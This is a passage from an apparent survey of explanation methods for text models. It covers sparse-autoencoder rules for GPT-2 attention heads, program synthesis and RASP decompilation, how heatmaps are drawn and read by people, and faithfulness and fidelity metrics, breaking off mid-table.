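With contextual decomposition, the user still has to choose which phrase to score, and a 40-word review contains 820 runs of consecutive words. Murdoch's thesis describes a follow-up method that chooses phrases automatically. The method starts with small groups of words, merges them according to their contextual decomposition scores, and shows the result as a tree. It also works on networks other than LSTMs.

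### What an attention head computes

Transformers have no forget gates. They move information between words through attention heads, and GPT-2 small has 144 of these. At each position in the text, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, the head's output at position $t$ is

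$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}W_Vx_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{k\le t}e^{s_{t,k}}},\qquad s_{t,i}=x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_Kx_i$$

The head computes a query from the current position and a key from the other position, and the score $s_{t,i}$ measures how well they match. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so one word can gain attention only if others lose it.

The vectors themselves are unreadable, so Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to rewrite each one as a sum of features:

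$$x_i\approx\sum_j f_j(x_i)\,d_j$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_j$, and $f_j(x_i)$ is its strength at position $i$. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers can name a first-layer feature after the words that activate it, such as "If". Friedman and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the output of every head. An output feature has a vector $u$ and becomes active when the head's output points far enough along $u$.

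Putting the sum of features into the attention formulas leaves two numbers to look up:

$$\text{value score}(k)=d_k^\top W_V^\top u,\qquad \text{attention score}(q,k)=d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_Kd_k$$

The value score measures how much input feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a position with feature $q$ attends to a position with feature $k$. Anyone with the weights and the feature directions can compute both without running the model on any text.

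### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

If feature $q$ attends strongly to feature $k$, and $k$ has a positive value score, the output feature $u$ becomes active at $q$ whenever $k$ appears earlier. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule and write it $[k]\ldots[q]\to u$. For example, one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small follows the rule "[If] ... [then]", so it is active at "then" if "If" appears earlier in the text.

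The words in a skip-gram rule don't have to be adjacent, unlike those in Murdoch and Szlam's phrases, so a rule "[not] ... [bad] → positive" would match reviews in which the two words are far apart. But the review classifier ignores word order, while GPT-2's heads attend only backwards, so describing the classifier would also require the reverse rule, "[bad] ... [not] → positive".

An absence rule arises when $q$ attends strongly to a feature with a negative value score. Friedman and colleagues found an output feature that is active at the end of web addresses, following the rule "[://] ... [com]". The presence of "twitter" in the text suppresses this feature. "Com" attends more strongly to "twitter" (attention score 0.097, value score −0.007) than to "://" (attention score 0.079, value score 0.119).

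A value score of −0.007 is tiny, so most of the suppression probably comes from "twitter" drawing attention away from "://". Suppose "://" normally gets 80% of the attention from "com", and all feature strengths are 1. It then adds 0.8 × 0.119, or about 0.095, to the output feature. If "twitter" takes half of the attention, the share of "://" falls to 40% and its contribution to 0.048, while "twitter" itself subtracts only another 0.0035. Friedman and colleagues call features that draw attention away in this way distractors.

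Counting rules also come from competition for attention. A head can give the first token a large fixed score, so that this token receives the attention the other words don't. Suppose $e^s$ is 4 for the first token, 1 for each occurrence of "games", and almost 0 for the other words. One "games" receives 1/5 of the attention, two receive 2/6 and three receive 3/7. If the output feature becomes active only when "games" receives at least 40% of the attention, it does so at the third occurrence. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Words that promote a feature can also compete with words that suppress it, and the outcome then depends on which are more numerous.

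### How well the rules describe GPT-2 small

The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, and any two can form a pair, so each output feature has an enormous number of possible rules. For each one, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and the 100 queries that attend most strongly to each key. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their scores or by a gradient-based estimate of each pair's effect, computed on sample texts. They then joined the top pairs with "or" to describe the feature. The gradient ranking needed fewer rules to catch most activations but produced more false alarms.

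The rules were tested on how well they predicted whether a feature would be active at a given point in a text, using 100 features from every attention head. For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules gave a good description. In later layers the rules did worse and needed more terms, possibly because the autoencoders' features are a poor basis for describing those layers.

Each head's autoencoder has 2,048 output features, so describing all 144 heads with a hundred rules per feature would take about 29 million rules. These would still leave out the feed-forward layers between the heads. For some features, a single rule mostly describes the feature, as with "[If] ... [then]". Another feature, active in texts about cars, needs a longer list that pairs words like "vehicle" and "truck" with words like "sober" and "cruise".

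The test was also fairly easy. The active examples were those with the highest activations, and the inactive ones were random text. Few random texts closely resemble the active examples, so a rule that is far too broad can still do well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their rules use only one feature at each position. For example, "if" and "then" might attract each other in general but not when they are very far apart, and a rule based only on words would not capture that.

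The paper's figures for how common absence rules are do not quite match. It puts the share of first-layer features with a distractor at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. It also says that a majority of skip-gram features have one, apparently counting all layers. That majority is compatible with the lower first-layer figures if distractors are more common in later layers, and a graph in the appendix does show the share rising with depth. Distractors are therefore common from the first layer on, but the figures do not support an exact share.

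The count is rough. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took only the top key-query pair and looked for any other feature that attracted more attention from the query and had a negative value score. A feature with a value score of −0.001 would count as a distractor but one with a score of +0.001 would not, although both would draw attention away from the key almost equally. Distractors found in the weights may also rarely appear in real text. Only 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor.

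As predicted, activations were lower on average in texts that contained a distractor. Friedman and colleagues also added a distracting word to the start of texts that activated a first-layer feature. The activation fell, and fell further as they added more copies, up to four.

### Why examples cannot reveal an absence rule

Researchers usually work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. For the web-address feature, these texts contain addresses but not "twitter", because "twitter" lowers the activation. Someone who read a thousand of them would conclude that the feature detects web addresses and have no reason to suspect an exception.

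A heatmap can only colour words that are in the text, so it can't show when an output depends on words that are missing. For example, the review classifier labels "The soup was cold" as "negative" because the review contains neither "good" nor the pair "not" and "bad". Deleting any of the four words doesn't change the output, so LIME scores them all at zero and the heatmap is blank.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied how image classifiers encode the absence of a concept. They say a neuron does this if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a network might recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout, but a heatmap of a setter photo can't highlight a snout that isn't there. They suggest computing the heatmap scores for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where the other breed's snout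 shows up as negative evidence. They also suggest looking for the inputs that activate a neuron least.

Both ideas should also work for text, although Hesse and colleagues tested them only on images. If a text contains "twitter", a heatmap of word scores for the web-address feature could show that word in the colour for negative evidence. But it is hard to know which texts to try. Friedman and colleagues' method has an advantage here because it finds possible distractors in the weights, including ones that don't appear in any example in the dataset.

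Important distractors are hard to find in a large model, even with access to its weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of features in much the same way, but for single prompts given to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends on the word "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". The heads involved attended to the first "Sally" partly because of a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing that feature in the keys of those heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead.

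The contributions of the pairs of features, together with a bias and an error term, add up exactly to the attention score for one position. They don't fully explain the attention weight, because that also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions and include some in their examples, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses only the model's weights. It applies a softmax to the attention scores between features to estimate how each feature would divide its attention among all the others, and uses this to find features with a specialised role in a head.

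### Programs instead of rules

A program can express in a few lines what would take hundreds of separate rules. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model examples of the attention weights from each attention head in four transformers. For each head, the model wrote a short Python program to predict the weights from the text alone. Producing the 1,664 programs cost about $150.

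The researchers scored each program by how much its predicted attention weights overlapped with the real ones. For each pair of positions, they took the smaller and the larger of the two weights, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 0.7 and 0.3 between two words and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head, so the researchers let each head use any program in the collection. With this choice, the average overlap for GPT-2 small was 69% in the main text but 61% in the appendix. For the larger Llama-3B, it was 79%.

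Unlike a list of words, a program can also replace the head inside the model. The program supplies the attention weights, while the network still computes the information that the head passes on. Hayes and colleagues started with the heads that their programs matched best. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. On question-answering tests, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss.

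They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of those heads, but their own comparison weakens this conclusion. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. On the question-answering tests, removing heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama, so replacing heads up to that point is a weak test of the programs. The better evidence is that the programs beat removal when more heads were replaced, and that they gave better perplexity than removal at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

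Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, turned whole transformers into programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their method first translates the network into a RASP program that computes the same thing, assuming that simplifying one normalising step does no harm. It then removes every part of the program that makes little difference to the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count how often each character occurs and return the most frequent one.

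Unlike Murdoch and Szlam, Huang and colleagues checked their programs against the network's own answers, accepting a program only if it matched the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. When networks still worked on inputs longer than those in training, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on all six tasks where the network could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that those networks had not learned a simple algorithm.

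Several of the recovered programs are counting rules. One network had learned which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets, with at most four open at once. Its program allows a closing bracket only if the string so far has more opening brackets than closing ones, and allows the string to end only if the two numbers are equal.

These were small networks, each trained on a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because its training data are so varied. They think language models may still contain short programs for particular tasks, and point out that attention heads in real language models perform the copying step that their method recovered from a small network. They have not yet tried the method on a language model.

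## Drawing the explanation as a heatmap

Few readers want a single prediction explained by a Python program or a list of a hundred rules, so most tools show a heatmap instead. Turning an explanation into colours requires several choices, and each can change what a reader concludes from the same explanation.

*Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) considered bold and italic type, underlining and text size as well as colour. Colour worked well in its preliminary experiments, while text of varying size is often hard to read. Colour can also show more than one value at once. For a model that assigns topics to words, the paper gives each topic its own hue and suggests fading it towards white where the assignment is less certain. However, colour-blind readers may confuse the hues.

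### From scores to colours

Suppose a network labels the review "The gnocchi was good, not bad" as positive. Many networks split unusual words into pieces, so a scoring method might give 0.10 to "gn", −0.25 to "oc" and 0.05 to "chi". To colour the whole word, the software has to merge the three scores. Adding them gives −0.10, averaging gives −0.03, and keeping the one furthest from zero gives −0.25. Adding keeps the total over the whole text the same, which matters for Shapley values because they add up to the model's output.

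The table shows how deep each word's colour would be under four ways of drawing the same scores, with the pieces of "gnocchi" added together. Green marks words that support the positive label and red marks words that count against it. The last column leaves out any score smaller than a quarter of the largest.

| Word | Score | Fixed scale, −1 to 1 | Scaled by the largest score | Scaled, sign dropped | Scaled, small scores cut |
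|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | green, 50% | green, 100% | orange, 100% | green, 100% |
| bad | −0.30 | red, 30% | red, 60% | orange, 60% | red, 60% |
| not | 0.20 | green, 20% | green, 40% | orange, 40% | green, 40% |
| gnocchi | −0.10 | red, 10% | red, 20% | orange, 20% | blank |
| The | 0.02 | green, 2% | green, 4% | orange, 4% | blank |
| was | −0.01 | red, 1% | red, 2% | orange, 2% | blank |

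Dropping the sign is the most misleading change here, because "bad" counts against the positive label, but the orange version makes it look like a stronger reason for that label than "not". A one-sided scale suits scores that are never negative, such as attention weights. Treescope's *text_on_color*, a function that prints a word on a coloured background, uses a two-sided scale by default and switches to a one-sided scale if the user sets a minimum. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a guide to an explanation library that works mainly with images, lists separate colour maps for signed and unsigned scores.

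Whether readers can compare the heatmaps of two texts depends on how the scores are scaled. ELI5 divides by the largest absolute score, so the strongest word always gets the full colour. If every score in the review were ten times smaller, the heatmap would look the same. ELI5 uses one range for all the labels it explains, which keeps the colours for "positive" and "negative" comparable. DIANNA uses a fixed scale from −1 to 1 by default, which preserves differences between texts but leaves most words very pale. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) divides every score by the largest in its whole dataset, 0.405. This keeps texts comparable, but a single extreme score would make all the others look faint.

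A cut-off removes clutter, but its effect depends on earlier choices, such as how the scores of a word's pieces are combined. When the scores are added together, "gnocchi" falls below the cut-off and loses its colour. If the software had instead kept the score furthest from zero, the word would have a score of −0.25 and the third-deepest colour in the review. ELI5 removes the background only from words whose scores are practically zero.

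Even the direction of the colours varies. One version of DIANNA's documentation gives the default colour map as "bwr", which runs from blue for low values to red for high ones. Another version gives "RdBu", which runs from red to blue. A word that supports the label is therefore red in the first version and blue in the second. LIME's own display, as shown in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, uses orange for support and blue for opposition. It also includes a bar chart of the largest scores beside the text, so the reader doesn't have to judge them by colour alone.

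### Graded colours and on-off highlights

Word scores need graded colours, while a rule needs only on-off highlighting because a word is either in the rule or not. For the long review with "good", "not" and "bad", a LIME heatmap would show "good" at full colour intensity and the other two words at 29%. An anchor heatmap would highlight only "good".

A reader may wrongly conclude from the first picture that "not" on its own is a weak reason, and from the second that "not" and "bad" are irrelevant.

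Giving two words the same colour also means different things in the two displays. In an anchor, it means that the two words together are enough for the prediction, while in a LIME heatmap it means that each word has the same average effect, which doesn't show whether the model needs both.

### Three models with the same heatmap

Three simple models show how much this can hide. Each looks only for "not" and "bad" in a long review that contains both. One returns 1 only if both words are present, another returns 1 if either is present, and the third adds 0.5 for each word present. All three return 1 for the full review.

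With a very wide kernel, LIME gives "not" and "bad" a score of 0.5 each for all three models, and only the intercepts differ. For the model that needs both words, the 0.5 comes from the formula for a product of two words. The "either" model is the sum of the two single-word models minus that product, so each word's score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The averaging model gives each word a weight of 0.5.

| Model | Output with one word left | Output with neither | LIME's intercept |
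|---|---|---|---|
| both words needed | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| either word enough | 1 | 0 | +1/6 |
| average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The intercept belongs to no word, so there is no place for it on a heatmap. A reader who sees two equally green words cannot tell whether deleting one of them would change the output completely, by half or not at all.

At LIME's default bandwidth, the scores differ between the three models. Each word gets about 0.63 if the model needs both words, 0.37 if either is enough and 0.50 if the model averages them. Scaling by the largest score removes this difference, because both words then get the full colour in every case. Kernel SHAP doesn't distinguish the models either. It gives each word 0.5 in all three, and its intercept is always 0 because each model returns 0 for an empty text.

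Highlighting an anchor distinguishes the first two models. The anchor contains both words if the model needs both, and just one if either is enough. The averaging model is still a problem because an anchor needs a label, which requires a cut-off for the model's score. With a cut-off of 0.4, one word is enough for a positive label, so the anchor looks like the one for the "either" model. With a cut-off of 0.6, it looks like the one for the "both" model.

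Colour cannot mark missing words either, which is why heatmaps miss absence rules.

### How people read coloured words

A heatmap can mislead even when its colours represent the scores perfectly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English reviews with words in different depths of red. After each review, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought a particular word had been to the model. The researchers assigned the colours at random to separate the effect of colour from the effects of the words themselves.

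Colour had the strongest effect on the ratings, with a test statistic of 729 compared with 4.4 for the next strongest factor, so people mostly read the heatmap as intended. But several irrelevant factors also had statistically significant effects. At the same depth of colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and gradually rose over the session. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings.

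A word's rank within its sentence was the factor with the statistic of 4.4. People gave a word a lower rating if other words nearby were darker, even when its own colour was the same. One participant said they rated "Best" a 2 because other words were a deeper red. This weakens the case for a fixed colour scale, since readers who judge colours against each other lose much of the information the scale preserves.

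Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. They then ran a third study with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length was the only distorting factor that was significant in all three studies. Capital letters mattered only in the German study, where words entirely in capitals got the highest ratings, though that estimate was very uncertain.

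Some of these effects may not be misreadings, because participants had to say how important they *thought* the word was, which invites their own judgement. One of them rated a full stop at 3 despite its red colour, because a full stop seemed unlikely to matter. That person saw the colour correctly but didn't believe it, which was reasonable given that the colours were random. The effect of sentiment may have the same cause. The effect of word length is harder to explain this way, and Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words look more important because their coloured area is larger.

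Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi and colleagues examined, for instance, whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems in "New York". They used Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model, and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values.

With random colours, a darker left neighbour from the same phrase made a moderately coloured word seem more important, while a darker neighbour from outside the phrase made it seem less important. With SHAP values, only right neighbours from the same phrase had a significant effect, and its direction depended on how dark the rated word was.

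Both experiments found that neighbouring words can influence readers, but they differed on which neighbours do. The effects were also small. With random colours, the test statistic was 581 for a word's own colour and at most 1.5 for any neighbour effect, and one of the three significant effects had a p-value of 0.049. Jacovi and colleagues say their study shows only that such an influence exists in one common setting.

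### Bars, corrected colours and written reasons

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study, in which each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars. The bars had the same width for every word and were separate from the text.

Bars removed the effect of word length, as the researchers had predicted, but not the effect of a word's rank within the sentence. The researchers had expected bars to remove that effect too, because every bar has a visible top and bottom to compare it with.

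Schuff and colleagues corrected the colours using the statistical model fitted to their first experiment. The model predicted which words people would overrate or underrate, and the researchers lightened or darkened those words step by step. For "I remain unhappy", this removed 84% of the predicted distortion. With real participants, ratings no longer drifted over the session, but this is weak evidence for the correction because the uncorrected colours showed no significant drift in this study either. The correction also introduced a new distortion from word length that was as bad as the old one.

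People may not prefer the more accurate display. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research abstracts with help from a model. The interface showed the model's attention weights as background colour, as text brightness or as a bar under each word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the usefulness of the highlighted words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. Bars also frustrated them most, scoring 49 for frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text.

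With only five participants, these differences are weak evidence about doctors in general. The experts also found none of the highlights very useful, but rated the model's predicted probability above 4. Carvallo and colleagues measured how useful participants found the displays, while Schuff and colleagues measured what distorted people's readings, so their findings about bars can both be right.

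People may prefer written explanations to coloured highlighting. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare highlighted words with a language model's written explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written version, the averages were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for low mental effort. The corresponding effect sizes (the average divided by the standard deviation) were 1.29, 1.19 and 0.66.

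The analysis treated 996 ratings as independent although each person gave about six, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The effects are still large enough that their direction is not in doubt. It is less clear that the ratings measured separate qualities, because satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99. Participants may have expressed one general preference under several headings.

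One of the written explanations was that the reviewer had bought the toy both for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday. A heatmap could colour both passages but could not show that they conflict.

However, the study gives no evidence that the written explanations were faithful. The prompt told the language model to make its own classification of the review and to give reasons of the kind people had mentioned in interviews. A second prompt asked it to make the result "convincing" and "trustworthy". The highlighted words came from a method that analyses a trained classifier, so participants were comparing an attempt to describe a model with a text designed to persuade them.

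### The cause that readers fill in

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that heatmaps have a problem that no choice of colours can solve. People understand behaviour by imagining an intention behind it. They do this with models, and even with moving shapes, as Heider and Simmel found in 1944.

A heatmap gives readers no grounds for assuming how the model used the marked words, because the model never uses the heatmap to reach its decision. Some readers may assume that the model summarised the text and then decided from the summary, in which case the unmarked words played no part. Others may assume that the model decided first and then marked supporting evidence, in which case the unmarked words could have mattered just as much.

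Jacovi and Goldberg see two ways to give a heatmap a more definite meaning. One is to turn it into an on-off highlight and treat the marked words as evidence for the decision, without claiming that they are enough. The other is to read it as a set of comparisons in which one part of the text mattered more than another. They add that people understand explanations by comparison with some alternative, and that LIME's alternative, a blend of thousands of texts with words missing, is unintuitive.

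An alternative is to build a model that predicts from its highlights alone. A selector picks some words and a predictor receives only those, so the highlighted words are certain to be the predictor's whole input. Jacovi and Goldberg show how the highlights can still hide the reason for a prediction. In their example, a film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The selector could classify the review as negative because of "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed". The reader would see an understandable mistake without learning of the bias that caused it.

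A selector could also signal its answer through the positions of the highlights, such as by marking the beginning of the text for one label and the end for another. To see if this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to guess a model's label from the positions alone, without the words. For three designs of this type, the network was right 52% to 63% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 35% to 42% on news topics, where chance is 25%. The positions therefore contain information about the label, and nothing in the design stops a predictor from using it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors did use it.

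Their remedy is to have the model read the whole text and make its prediction first. The selector then chooses some words, and a final check confirms that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. The highlight now supports the specific claim that these words are enough for the prediction. The selector cannot influence the decision, because the model has already made it. An anchor supports a similar claim, but that claim is based on many altered texts, whereas this check uses only one.

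Since many sets of words might pass the check, Jacovi and Goldberg also let the user ask why the model predicted its label rather than a particular alternative. The user marks words that seem to support the alternative. If the model predicts the alternative from those words alone, a search finds the fewest extra words that restore the original prediction.

For the long review, a user who expected a negative label might mark "bad". The review classifier does return negative for "bad" alone, but adding "not" turns the output positive, as would adding "good". A heatmap that colors "not" and "bad" pale green doesn't show these effects.

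In a real example, a BERT model labelled a business story about Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model labelled the article correctly. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the error.

The method works for on-off highlights but not for graded colours, and it needs a model that can handle fragments of text. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore trained theirs partly on randomly highlighted inputs, and the method may work less well on an existing model that wasn't trained this way. They illustrated the method with examples but did not test whether readers drew the right conclusions. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar analysis to many other methods. It compares what each method provides with the everyday concepts people use to understand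 behaviour, and identifies what is missing.

### Phrase trees and interaction plots

Some displays, such as phrase hierarchies, keep the relationships between words that a heatmap discards. A phrase hierarchy, like the tree Murdoch built from contextual decomposition scores, scores groups of words as well as single words. If a group's score is the model's output when only that group remains, the tree distinguishes the three models above. The scores for "not", "bad" and the pair would be 0, 0 and 1 for the model that needs both words; 1, 1 and 1 for the model that needs either one; and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the model that averages them.

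Trees work best when the related words are close together. If "not" comes at the start of a long review and "bad" at the end, a tree that joins only neighbouring groups combines them only after including nearly everything in between.

An interaction plot gives a score to each pair of words, wherever they are in the text. A simple version compares the output for the pair with the outputs for the separate words and for an empty text:

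$$I(a,b)=f(a,b)-f(a)-f(b)+f(\varnothing)$$

For "not" and "bad", the result is 1 if the model requires both words, −1 if either is enough and 0 if it averages them. A positive number means the words have more effect together than separately, and a negative one means they partly duplicate each other. The software can draw these numbers as lines between words or as a coloured grid. But a review of 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs, so the software has to leave most of them out.

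Showing only pairs of words can also be insufficient. The review classifier's formula has a term for all three words together, which stops a review that meets both conditions from counting twice. An interaction plot limited to pairs would omit this term, and its numbers would add up to 2 for the full review instead of 1.

Jacovi and colleagues see their results on neighbouring words as a reason to move beyond word-level colours, and suggest GrammarSHAP, a version of SHAP that accounts for sentence structure, as one alternative. Readers do seem to connect the words of a phrase whether or not the display groups them. But neither Jacovi and colleagues nor Schuff and colleagues tested trees or interaction plots, so it is unclear whether ordinary readers would understand these better than a heatmap.

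## Measuring agreement between the explanation and the model

Readers can understand a heatmap and still learn something false about the model, so asking them whether it looks right doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. Researchers therefore compare explanations with the model's behaviour. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so each test measures a stand-in for faithfulness, and Sun notes that these stand-ins rest on different assumptions.

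### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for the assumptions behind existing tests and found three, which they set out without endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If it holds, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. An explanation that can make predictions itself, such as a rule or a weighted sum, is unfaithful when its predictions differ from the model's. Fidelity measures how often the two sets of predictions agree, or how close they are.

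The assumption fails for programs that reach the same outputs by different steps, such as the original review classifier and the rewritten one that checks for "good" or "not" and then for "good" or "bad". LIME and Anchors use only a model's outputs, so apart from sampling noise they explain both versions identically. They therefore pass any test that compares explanations of equivalent models, whether or not they describe the steps either model takes.

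Real models can also agree on answers while depending on different parts of the text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt and measured how much each deletion changed a model's preference between the two answers. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their original preferences but only 0.45 between the effects of the deletions.

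Part of this gap arises because the correct answer differs between questions. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation between preferences was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a correct answer. When both models were right, the gap could reverse. The effect of a deletion is the difference between two predictions, so a deletion would have the same effect on models that agreed on every text, including the shortened ones. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the model assumption, but it does show that agreement on ordinary texts need not extend to altered ones.

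On an easy task, the assumption may hold fairly well. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared 100 models that all reached 100% test accuracy on a task where a single word determines the answer. The models' explanations were quite similar, but less so when the words in the training texts were shuffled.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It justifies stability tests, which count a method as unfaithful if its explanations change when the text and the output barely change. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since proving it would require checking an enormous number of inputs.

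The long review with "good", "not" and "bad" is a counterexample. Deleting "good" changes one word and leaves the output positive, but the classifier now depends entirely on "not" and "bad". A faithful explanation should therefore change a lot, which would lower its score on a stability test.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It justifies both heatmaps and tests that delete the highlighted words. It fails for phrases like "not bad", where the effect comes from the two words together. It also fits poorly when a model compares two sentences. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They concluded that highlighting can hardly express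 logical relations between words.

### Faithful enough, and for which texts

Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to find counterexamples and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call this unproductive, because any approximation will fail on some inputs, as every weighted sum does for the review classifier.

They propose grading faithfulness instead. Researchers could grade a method by model and task, since it may be good enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They could also grade it by region of the input space, such as a group of similar texts. For example, a score of 1 for "good" and 0 for every other word describes the review classifier perfectly on texts that contain neither "not" nor "bad".

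This is a sensible proposal, but a graded claim needs a scale and a statement of where it applies. Jacovi and Goldberg left both as a challenge to the field. Fidelity supplies a scale, and the score depends heavily on which texts are used to measure it.

### Calculating fidelity

Suppose $f$ is the model, $g$ is the explanation and $z$ is a text drawn at random from a neighbourhood $N$. If both return classes, fidelity is the probability that they agree:

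$$\text{fidelity}=P_{z\sim N}\big(g(z)=f(z)\big)$$

If both return scores, a common measure is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z)-g(z))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(z))}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match. Zero means the explanation does no better than always guessing the model's average output, and a negative value means it does worse. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also lists rank correlation, which measures only whether the explanation ranks texts in the same order as the model.

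For the long review, LIME with a very wide kernel gave scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 and an intercept of about 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.5, this sum gives the wrong class only when "good" is gone and both "not" and "bad" remain. If each word survives with probability one half, this happens with probability 1/8, so the fidelity is 7/8. In LIME's own sampling, the share $t$ of surviving words is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability of an error is

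$$\int_0^1 t^2(1-t)\,dt=\frac{1}{12}$$

which gives a fidelity of 11/12. The table adds a neighbourhood of lightly altered texts, in which each word survives with probability 0.9. It also gives the fidelity of a trivial explanation that always answers "positive".

| Neighbourhood | LIME's sum, same class | Always "positive" | LIME's sum, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's own sampling | 91.7% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
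| each word kept with probability 0.5 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 0.72 |
| each word kept with probability 0.9 | 91.9% | 98.1% | −1.2 |

The sum and the classifier are the same in every row. Fidelity on the lightly altered texts is 91.9%, but the trivial explanation scores clearly higher, and $R^2$ is well below zero. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the neighbourhood and how a simple baseline scores. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how the neighbourhood is defined and the share of test cases in which the local fit is acceptable.

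Comparing only classes also ignores most of the information in the scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, LIME's sum is classed as positive exactly when "good" is present, so scores of 1 for "good" and 0 for "not" and "bad" would have the same fidelity. But when half of the words remain, $R^2$ is 0.72 for LIME's scores and 0.47 for the simpler scores.

The texts used to measure fidelity should also differ from those used to fit the explanation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, point out that implementations of LIME don't appear to hold back any texts for testing. This risks overfitting when there are few texts, as with the 20 that LIME-LLM uses.

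A stricter standard requires equal outputs on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with fidelity on a finite set of points and notes that various standards lie in between. For the review classifier, checking the eight combinations of its three words is enough to establish equality, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all.

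### What a high figure can hide

A simple model can match most of a network's output and still miss what made the network worth training. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model matched the network with an $R^2$ of 0.92. The table compares each model's predictions with the actual costs.

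| Model | $R^2$ on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
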